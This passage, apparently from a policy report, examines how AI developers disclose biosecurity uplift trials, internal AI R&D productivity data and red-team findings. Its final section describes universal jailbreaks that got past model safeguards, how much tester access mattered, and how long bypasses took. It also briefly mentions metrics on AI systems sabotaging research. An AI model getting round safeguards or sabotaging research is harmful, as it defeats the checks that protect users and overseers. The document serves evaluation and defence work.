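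The ratio becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model makes a new ability possible, and would give it the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, an infinite ratio could easily arise by chance. If none of 50 people in the control group succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, and one lucky success in the model group would make the ratio infinite.

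### What the Active Site trial found

The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The table also shows the individual tasks, including two outside the core sequence, measuring liquids with a pipette and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The success rates for pipetting, DNA assembly, virus production and RNA measurement were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues reported.

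| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
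| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The largest difference was in cell culture, but the largest ratio was in RNA measurement, where the difference was under four points. None of these results was statistically significant. Among people who had attended nearly every session, Hong and colleagues did find a significant difference in cell culture, at 80% against 63%. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

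The models seem to have helped people get further even when they did not finish a task. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the model group reached each step except the final one in DNA assembly. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to the models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval and an 85.5% probability that the models help at least somewhat.

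Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated the beginners in both groups, but by far more in the model group. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result.

The participants' records help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory work. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. Participants who used models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. A specialist might have spotted the models' mistakes, but a beginner has little knowledge to check the answers against. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps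 because video shows sterile technique better than text does.

Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model find the problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

### Why the result leaves so much open

The trial neither showed nor ruled out uplift on its primary endpoint. The interval for the difference includes a near doubling of beginners' success rate, from 6.6% to 13%. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

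The trial's evidence is strong enough to reject the forecast difference, but not the forecast ratio. The forecasters expected 27% and 12%, a difference of 15 points, which is well above the upper limit of 6.9. The ratio of those forecasts is 2.25, which is still inside the interval for the ratio.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test for results like this. Researchers state in advance the smallest effect that would worry them, then test whether they can rule out an effect that large. Their example is a ratio of 5. The upper limit in Active Site's trial was 2.62, so someone with that threshold could take reassurance from the trial, but someone who would worry about a doubling could not.

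METR says trials may understate what a model can do in the world because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well, and other developers may take months to build tools that make the model more useful. Active Site's trial was easier in some ways than a real attacker's work would be, because it provided a fully equipped laboratory and presented the work as separate tasks. Even the participants who succeeded therefore did not show that they could run a whole project. Both groups in the trial had these advantages, so it is hard to tell how the advantages affected the measured uplift.

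The result might well be different with later models. Better answers about DNA sequences would remove one obstacle the participants faced, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer biology system, Biomni Lab, that makes fewer sequence errors. People are also getting more practice with AI. But correct sequences would not make anyone better at keeping cells free of contamination.

The strongest newer evidence of uplift comes from computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes a study in which beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The review relies on the Active Site trial for evidence about hands-on work by beginners. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested beginners with a 2026 model.

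Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to avoid running a new trial for every model. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. They would run human trials only for spot checks and when a prediction is worrying. The method needs many comparable trials, but Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine evaluations of people using AI on harmful tasks in their review, and these use different tasks and scoring methods.

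### Trials that developers have run

One of the nine appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons, and according to Vaccaro and colleagues, those with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group. That result was statistically significant, but the ratios for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.5) were not.

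Vaccaro and colleagues report that the card gave no sample size and no data. Without the sample size, readers cannot tell whether Sonnet 4's result was not statistically significant because the model helped little or because few people took part. Paskov and colleagues cite this card as an example of omitting key details of methods for safety reasons. One of the experts they interviewed said that model cards often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did "an intensive planning exercise".

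These details might explain why the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell. The model's system card had reported a significant ratio of 2.1 on a task that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in the same words. A few months later, the ratio was 1.5 and no longer significant. The participants, the scoring or the control group may have changed, or the difference may be chance.

Opus 4 was also one of the models available in the Active Site trial. The two results are compatible, because a beginner could write a much better plan with a model's help and still be unable to carry it out. A reader who saw only the ratio of 2.5 might expect a much larger effect in the laboratory than the trial found.

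Amazon published a much fuller account in July 2026, in a research paper rather than a system card. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the internet and another used a pre-release model. A third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model, so the researchers could separate the model's help with a first draft from its help with improving an existing plan. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to.

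The study shows that a model can give good answers without providing material uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed and 19% of the biological ones, but neither field met the study's standard for "material uplift". Of the four fields, only the radiological one did. A test that graded only the model's answers would have raised concern about all four. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the thresholds when they retested it.

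For a result to count as material uplift, the model had to raise scores on at least one measure by a tenth of the scale or more, and the increase had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. This was a demanding standard, since an attacker would need help with only one or the other. In the chemical field, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count. The scores were experts' estimates of whether a plan would work, since nobody could test one.

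### What can go wrong

People in the control group may use AI anyway. In a drug trial, patients in the control group usually cannot get the drug, but anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Active Site supplied the computers, blocked AI tools and kept the groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people in the control group still later reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Such cheating usually shrinks the measured uplift, which makes a model look safer than it is. Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest a post-trial amnesty for participants who admit to breaking the rules.

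The model can also change during the trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. A company could prevent this by keeping the same version available until the trial ends. Researchers who depend on a public service may not know that the model has changed.

Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. Researchers can keep the people who assess the results from knowing who had AI, as Active Site did. Participants' expectations matter less if the aim is to learn what people achieve in practice, because people also have expectations about AI outside a study.

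A trial measures how well people use a model now, but the decision to release it depends partly on how well they will use it over the next few years. An interviewee at an AI company thought that a complete newcomer to AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. The control group's performance will change too, as free models improve and ordinary software increasingly includes AI.

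It is also hard to know whether a safe task is a good substitute for a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing each task by features such as the expertise and time it requires, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers cannot run that check on the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to assume that a relationship found among safer tasks also holds for those. In an appendix, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation in uplift unexplained.

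Experts on method disagree about how strong the evidence from a trial should be. Kelly and colleagues set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, and are concerned about how often published findings fail to replicate. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the level at 0.05 and want lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, because they think missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The cell culture result among regular attenders, with a p-value of 0.025, would meet Vaccaro and colleagues' standard but not Kelly and colleagues'. It seems reasonable to require strong evidence before calling uplift an established fact, but to take precautions on weaker evidence.

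### What a disclosed uplift study should contain

STREAM, the reporting standard for biology and chemistry benchmarks, does not cover these trials. A developer could therefore meet every one of its criteria and publish nothing about its experiments with people. The methodological papers and the trials themselves suggest a list like this:

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The threat model, and the routes to harm that the trial left out | To avoid treating a result about one route as a result about all of them |
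| The number of participants, their background and AI experience, and how many dropped out | To judge how precise the result is and whom it applies to |
| What the control group could use, and any known cheating | To know what the model was compared with |
| The model versions, tools and safeguards, with any changes during the trial | To tell a lack of ability from a refusal |
| The training and time that participants had | To judge whether they could make good use of the model |
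| The tasks, the definition of success and a harmless example | To judge how closely the trial resembles the real danger |
| Who assessed the results, and whether they knew the groups | To detect bias in the scoring |
| Results for both groups on every planned outcome, with intervals | To work out differences and ratios, and see the outcomes that showed nothing |
| The smallest effect that would have caused concern | To tell whether a null result is reassuring |
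| The preregistration, with every later change and the reason for it | To check that nobody chose the test after seeing the answer |
| Who paid for the trial, and who could edit or block the report | To weigh conflicts of interest |

Active Site's trial shows why changes to the plan belong on the list. After the trial ended, but before the researchers knew who was in which group, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that they had given participants too little DNA to produce the original amount. That sounds reasonable, and readers can judge for themselves because Hong and colleagues disclosed the change. They also disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

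A public preregistration could reveal dangerous information, such as the details of a weapons scenario. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep a secure register, with controlled access and an independent review of the methods before each trial begins. The institutes would then know about trials whose results were never published.

Null results should be reported in the same way as positive ones. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Academic journals have tended to favour positive findings, but a developer may prefer to publish a null result because it makes the model look safe. Either preference would distort the published evidence. A null result should come with its confidence interval and, ideally, an equivalence test, since "no significant difference"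 may only mean that the trial was too small.

A developer that withholds information should say what kind, why, and which independent body has seen it. Active Site asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts to review the risks of publishing, and then released its protocol, statistical plan and analysis code. Some researchers will have to withhold more, such as a scoring guide for weapons plans, which could show an attacker what a good plan contains. But the number of participants wouldn't help an attacker, so security is a poor reason to withhold it.

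## What can staff surveys and internal productivity data tell outsiders?

AI companies also study how much their models help their own staff. A company whose models speed up AI research can build better models sooner, and those models may speed up the research again. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that this could produce dangerous abilities as well as useful ones before safety research and public institutions are ready for them. It could also leave too few people who understand the research well enough to catch mistakes in it.

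Benchmarks are a poor guide to daily work, so they reveal little about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Some companies' safety policies depend on whether it is. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at fitting two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed such a threshold unless it publishes something about its own work.

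### What a company could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. For each one they judge how easily a company could collect the data and how sensitive the data would be, for example because rivals could learn from it. These seven bear most directly on how much of the research AI is doing:

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of AI research tasks | High | Low | Real research is longer and has vaguer goals |
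| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low | Answers are subjective |
| Researchers' use of time, tracked by software | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent is a poor guide to the quality of the work |
| How a company divides its computing power among activities | Moderate to high | High | Market demand also changes the division |
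| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate how much they relied on AI |

The other seven cover tests of a company's monitoring, tests for misaligned behaviour, gains in computing efficiency, defects in AI-written work, attempts by AI systems to sabotage research, the number and performance of researchers, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval.

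Surveys and benchmarks cost little to run and reveal little sensitive information, so companies have good reason to publish them, especially when the results are flattering. Data on computing power is much less subjective, because companies already track it closely for budgeting. If the computing power used by AI agents inside the company grew relative to the amount used to serve customers, that would suggest more automation. But publishing this data could also show rivals how large and productive the company's research is.

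Time-tracking software could provide more direct evidence by classifying what is on researchers' screens. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and reviewing its output would be a strong sign of automation. The software would miss the time people spend thinking away from the computer, and staff might reasonably object to it.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because any one of them can mislead. For example, the number of researchers at a company may rise as AI improves, because each person becomes more valuable until AI can do the last human tasks too. Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, which could leave little time to respond.

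### From faster tasks to faster AI progress

Suppose a researcher used to spend 60% of her working time on coding and data analysis, and AI now makes her four times as fast at them but doesn't help with the rest of her job. Coding and analysis now take 15% of her old working time instead of 60%, and the rest still takes 40%. She finishes a day's work in 55% of a day, so she is about 1.8 times as fast overall (1 ÷ 0.55). If AI did all the coding and analysis instantly, she would still be only 2.5 times as fast.

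This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example at the company, where staff now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck.

The calculation changes if coding and analysis take up 60% of her time now, with AI. Without AI, the same output would take four times as long for that 60% and the same time for the other 40%, for a total of 2.8 days for each day she works now. If a survey question refers to "your tasks" without specifying which set, the same person could answer either 1.8 or 2.8. The higher answer probably overstates the benefit, because she may be writing code that she would never have bothered to write by hand.

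METR separates gains in speed from gains in value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and value is how much more useful work a person produces. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to her project.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. According to Anthropic, the work would not have happened otherwise, so the company gained the value of having fewer errors, not the cost of four years of labour.

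Speeding up staff does not speed up AI progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, roughly estimates the speed of research as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is how many times faster staff work at everything they do and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. The post also assumes that research produces two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the other third.

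A fourfold speed-up on most of a researcher's tasks could make the researcher 1.8 times as fast overall. If everyone at a company sped up that much and computing power stayed the same, research would go about 1.4 times as fast and AI progress about 1.26 times as fast. The exponents used to estimate the last two figures are guesses, but a company that reports only the fourfold figure leaves readers to make all of these conversions themselves.

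### What happened when METR measured productivity

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI tools. On average, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%, so they were wrong even about whether it had saved them time.

That result is old by the standards of AI. *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of an interview with METR's Ajeya Cotra, reports that a more recent METR trial suggested the opposite, but that problems with its method limit confidence in the result. One problem is how developers choose their tasks. A trial using tasks they would have done before AI existed would measure how much faster AI makes their old work, while one using tasks they choose now that they have AI would measure how much longer their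 current work would take without it. METR thinks the tasks in both of its trials were probably somewhere in between, so the trials do not cleanly measure either effect.

Developers in such a trial also know that they may have to do any task they submit without AI, so they may leave out the tasks on which AI helps most. This would make the tools look less useful than they are, and the temptation grows as the tools improve.

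METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median answers to three questions about value were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

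METR asked about value in different ways to see whether people gave consistent answers. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. It also asked about the fraction of the value. METR designed that question to mirror the one about months, so someone who would have needed two months should have answered about a half. The answers did not match well, which surprised METR.

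METR also read the answers of seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or too sceptical. Their work may also benefit less from AI.

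The sample was not representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. The survey is therefore better evidence of the gap between speed and value than of the average gain among technical workers.

### Whom to ask, and how

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, define the question carefully and survey enough people. It also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, because they are closer to experts on what AI tools are worth and may be less biased than individual staff. METR would shorten its own survey because many participants complained of fatigue. It would also repeat the survey with the same people to compare their predictions with their later answers.

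Redwood Research, by contrast, is most interested in surveying employees who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means and have thought about AI forecasting, even if this makes the sample less representative. That would help with the confusion over definitions, but these employees may share assumptions about how fast AI is advancing. A company could survey both groups and publish the answers separately. Redwood would ideally like a third party to run the surveys, which could also make the results comparable between companies.

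Poor wording can be a problem in surveys about a model's abilities as well as those about productivity. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest-probability answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely".

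Employees read in the survey's introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a danger level. The table with the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which may have encouraged lower answers. Five people still chose a higher probability. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

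Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted the missing answer as a no. It recommended offering an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and information about how long each person had used the model.

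METR did agree that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating research in any important field. METR also pointed out that even a reliable survey would have missed part of the danger. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress might speed up enormously without full automation.

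### Anthropic's fourfold figure

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic reported this result in the model's system card, where it also argued that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

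Redwood objected that the card did not make clear what "productivity" meant or how firmly Anthropic believed the number. The post lists several possible meanings:

- AI might be worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- It might be worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because people have to coordinate and some work cannot be split up.
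- The work the company did last week might have taken four times as long without AI.
- The figure might reflect the share of the work that AI did, which is hard to convert into a gain in speed.

If Anthropic meant that everyone effectively works four times as fast, Redwood's formula implies that AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. The result depends heavily on how much research relies on labour rather than computing power. Redwood considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these give speeds of about 1.3 to 2.1 times the rate without AI.

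The same formula implies that a labour speed-up of about 5.3 times would double the pace of AI progress, whereas Anthropic's argument implies that doubling it would take a speed-up of 40 times. Even with the lowest exponent, a 40-fold speed-up would more than double the pace. This is only a rough check, because Redwood does not trust the formula for increases that large, but it suggests that Anthropic's fourfold figure did not mean that everyone worked four times as fast at everything. Redwood's own guess, made with low confidence, was a speed-up of about 1.55 times, which under the formula would make AI progress about 18% faster.

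Anthropic later clarified that the poll had asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work that people do only because AI makes it easy. It also said it expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, but it did not say how much lower. A later staff poll produced a 12-fold figure, which METR considered very weak evidence. If that figure meant that everyone worked 12 times as fast, AI progress would be nearly three times its normal pace under the formula.

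Some of Anthropic's other figures don't depend on what staff believe. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, but people may still have read all of it. Cotra would rather know what fraction of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed, with little human involvement, because that would show how much control people have handed over.

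Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose the next step in a research session better than its researchers had. On 129 occasions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. On 127 occasions when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic says that the comparison was not like for like. The 64% covers only occasions when the researcher had gone off course, so reporting it alone could lead readers to conclude that the model had better research judgement than the staff.

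### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. AL4 means Claude "leads": it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

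The scale came from Epoch AI, which has also published a list of over sixty tasks in AI research and development, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and has asked for corrections. A shared scale makes it easier to compare companies, though two companies could still rate the same work differently. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index would be affected if Claude tends to overrate or underrate its own part in the work.

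The index has a clear advantage over a benchmark because it covers actual work, and it doesn't require staff to imagine working without AI. But it doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Handing over 26% of the work may save little time if people spend most of their time on the work that Claude cannot lead, but it could save a lot if Claude has taken over the slowest quarter.

The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. For example, a company might record 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. If staff then give AI 34 extra tasks that nobody would have done before, AI leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although people still lead the same 99. Nothing published suggests that this happened at Anthropic. To rule it out, readers would need to know how much each kind of work had grown and how the index weights it.

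Anthropic also published some figures on how it uses its computing power. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research carried out by AI. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that these figures were conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. A single week may not be typical, and percentages don't show how much computing power the company has. But the figures show that a company can publish part of a measure that Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive.

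### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released a larger set of internal data in the same month. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of AI agent running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours in total for each human workday.

That figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Six hours spent on a failed approach add as much to the total as six hours spent solving a problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly points out that the number shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

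OpenAI found that each person running experiments ran more of them in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Use of its coding agents rose over the same period, but the company's computing power also grew a lot, which alone would let people run more experiments. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the increase in experiments came from the agents.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had stepped in at least once. The tasks were real, unlike those in a benchmark, but researchers choose what to delegate. If they learn which tasks agents are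 good at, the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents.

Some of OpenAI's evidence is less formal but harder to dismiss. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where posts rose to make up for it. Researchers seem to be getting help from agents instead of colleagues. This probably saves time, but OpenAI does not estimate how much.

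On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible dangerous cyber abilities. In the following week, across the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who knew only about the restriction might have assumed that OpenAI's research had slowed sharply, when the company had mostly moved its computing power to other models.

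OpenAI doesn't combine its measures into one productivity figure, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the individual measures. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to measure and published their own results. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders may struggle to verify such data, and that a company might understate automation if it feared government intervention. A company might also overstate automation to impress investors or recruits. Independent organisations could check the records or collect the data themselves.

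### Could companies report industry totals instead?

Companies might share more if nobody could trace a number back to them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. They suggest this kind of reporting for AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to sabotage research, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A third party could also collect the figures and publish an average.

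Cotra has discussed this option but doubts it would keep companies anonymous. Mogensen and Stockton quote her as saying that "there are few enough of them that people would be able to guess". Suppose three companies report the share of their code that AI writes, and the published average is 60%. If two have already announced 80% and 50%, anyone can work out that the third reported 50%. Each company also knows its own number, which makes the others easier to guess.

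An average can also hide the company that matters most. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 at four companies and by a factor of 4 at a fifth, the average is 1.76, and readers couldn't tell from it that one company might be pulling far ahead. Publishing the highest figure would solve this, but people would probably guess which company it came from.

The companies would first have to measure the same thing. Anthropic reports the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how long its agents run and how often they succeed, so an average of these figures would be meaningless. Agreeing on shared definitions would take work, but it would also make it easier to compare the figures that companies already publish.

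A government agency could instead collect the data and keep it confidential, much as central banks do with information from financial institutions. Cotra sees the appeal but thinks public disclosure would probably be more useful. Researchers are still working out which metrics matter and how to interpret them, and she thinks this requires open scientific discussion. A small agency with few technical staff might not understand the evidence quickly enough, or might fail to convince anyone else. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments would have struggled to get the necessary measures adopted if no one else had seen the data.

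Her argument is strongest for figures that reveal little about a company's methods, such as survey results or the share of code that AI reviews. It is weaker for a detailed breakdown of computing power, which could help a rival without telling the public much more than a rough percentage would. A company could publish the rough figure and let an independent organisation check it against the detailed records.

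## Which red-team findings can be shared safely?

Much of the information readers need to judge a red-team finding, such as how long the testers worked, is of little use to an attacker. A developer can share that information while withholding the full details of a successful attack on its safeguards, which would show others how to repeat it. If the developer says only that it red-teamed the model and fixed the problems, outsiders learn almost nothing.

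Red-teamers usually turn a model's safeguards off to look for dangerous abilities, and leave them on to test the safeguards themselves. A report should state which they did. Getting a model to plan a cyberattack with its safeguards off does not show that the public could get the same help. If the model answers a forbidden question with the safeguards on, the test has shown that they can fail, but the answer may be wrong or useless.

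### Why the results are hard to compare

Red-teamers, unlike people who run a benchmark, change their approach as they learn, so their findings depend on their skill, time, access and budget as well as on the model.

Suppose a team would need 50 hours on average to find a way past a model's safeguards, and is equally likely to find one in any hour. The team would have about an 18% chance of succeeding within 10 hours and an 86% chance within 100. A company that paid for only 10 hours of testing could probably report truthfully that the testers had found nothing. The team would have to search for about 150 hours without success before anyone could say with 95% confidence that the average was longer than 50 hours. Even then, the result would apply only to testers with similar skills and access.

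Testers' access can make a large difference to red-team results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks for dangerous content and immediately see how OpenAI's filters had classified each message. Real attackers can do neither, so they would probably need longer to find the same flaws. Computing power can also affect the results of capability tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

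Two tests of the same safeguards can also give very different numbers. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples in its own test set. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the flagship GPT-5.6 model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. The two organisations used different prompts and may disagree about which requests are dangerous, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

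If testers ran the same attacks on every model, the results would be easier to compare. But the attacks would then be a benchmark, and a developer could block all of those attacks and still leave the model open to new ones.

### What testers can publish without the method

A report can give the testers' expertise and hours, the version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the access the testers had. OpenAI published some of this for GPT-5.6. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI's automated search for attacks used high-end AI chips for a combined total of over 700,000 hours. But OpenAI did not give the number of human testers or their hours, so "more than a month" could mean one person working part-time or a team of 20.

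The report should also state how often the attack worked. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one, and tried the best one it found on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced the model's ability. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks with the original safeguards on, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. These figures would not help anyone reconstruct the attack.

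The fall from 10% to zero applies to only one attack. The same system card reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Readers need to know whether testers only retried the old attack after a fix or also looked for new ones. OpenAI reports doing both for its later model GPT-6 Astra.

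A success rate also needs some measure of severity, because a model can agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how often this Chinese model complied with harmful requests and, separately, how much relevant detail it gave. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so counting every answer as a success for the attacker would have exaggerated the danger.

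The time needed to break the safeguards is another useful figure. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. This suggests that safeguards had improved a lot, although AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time also depends on the testers' skill, so if they became more skilled between the two tests, the safeguards improved by more than the figure suggests.

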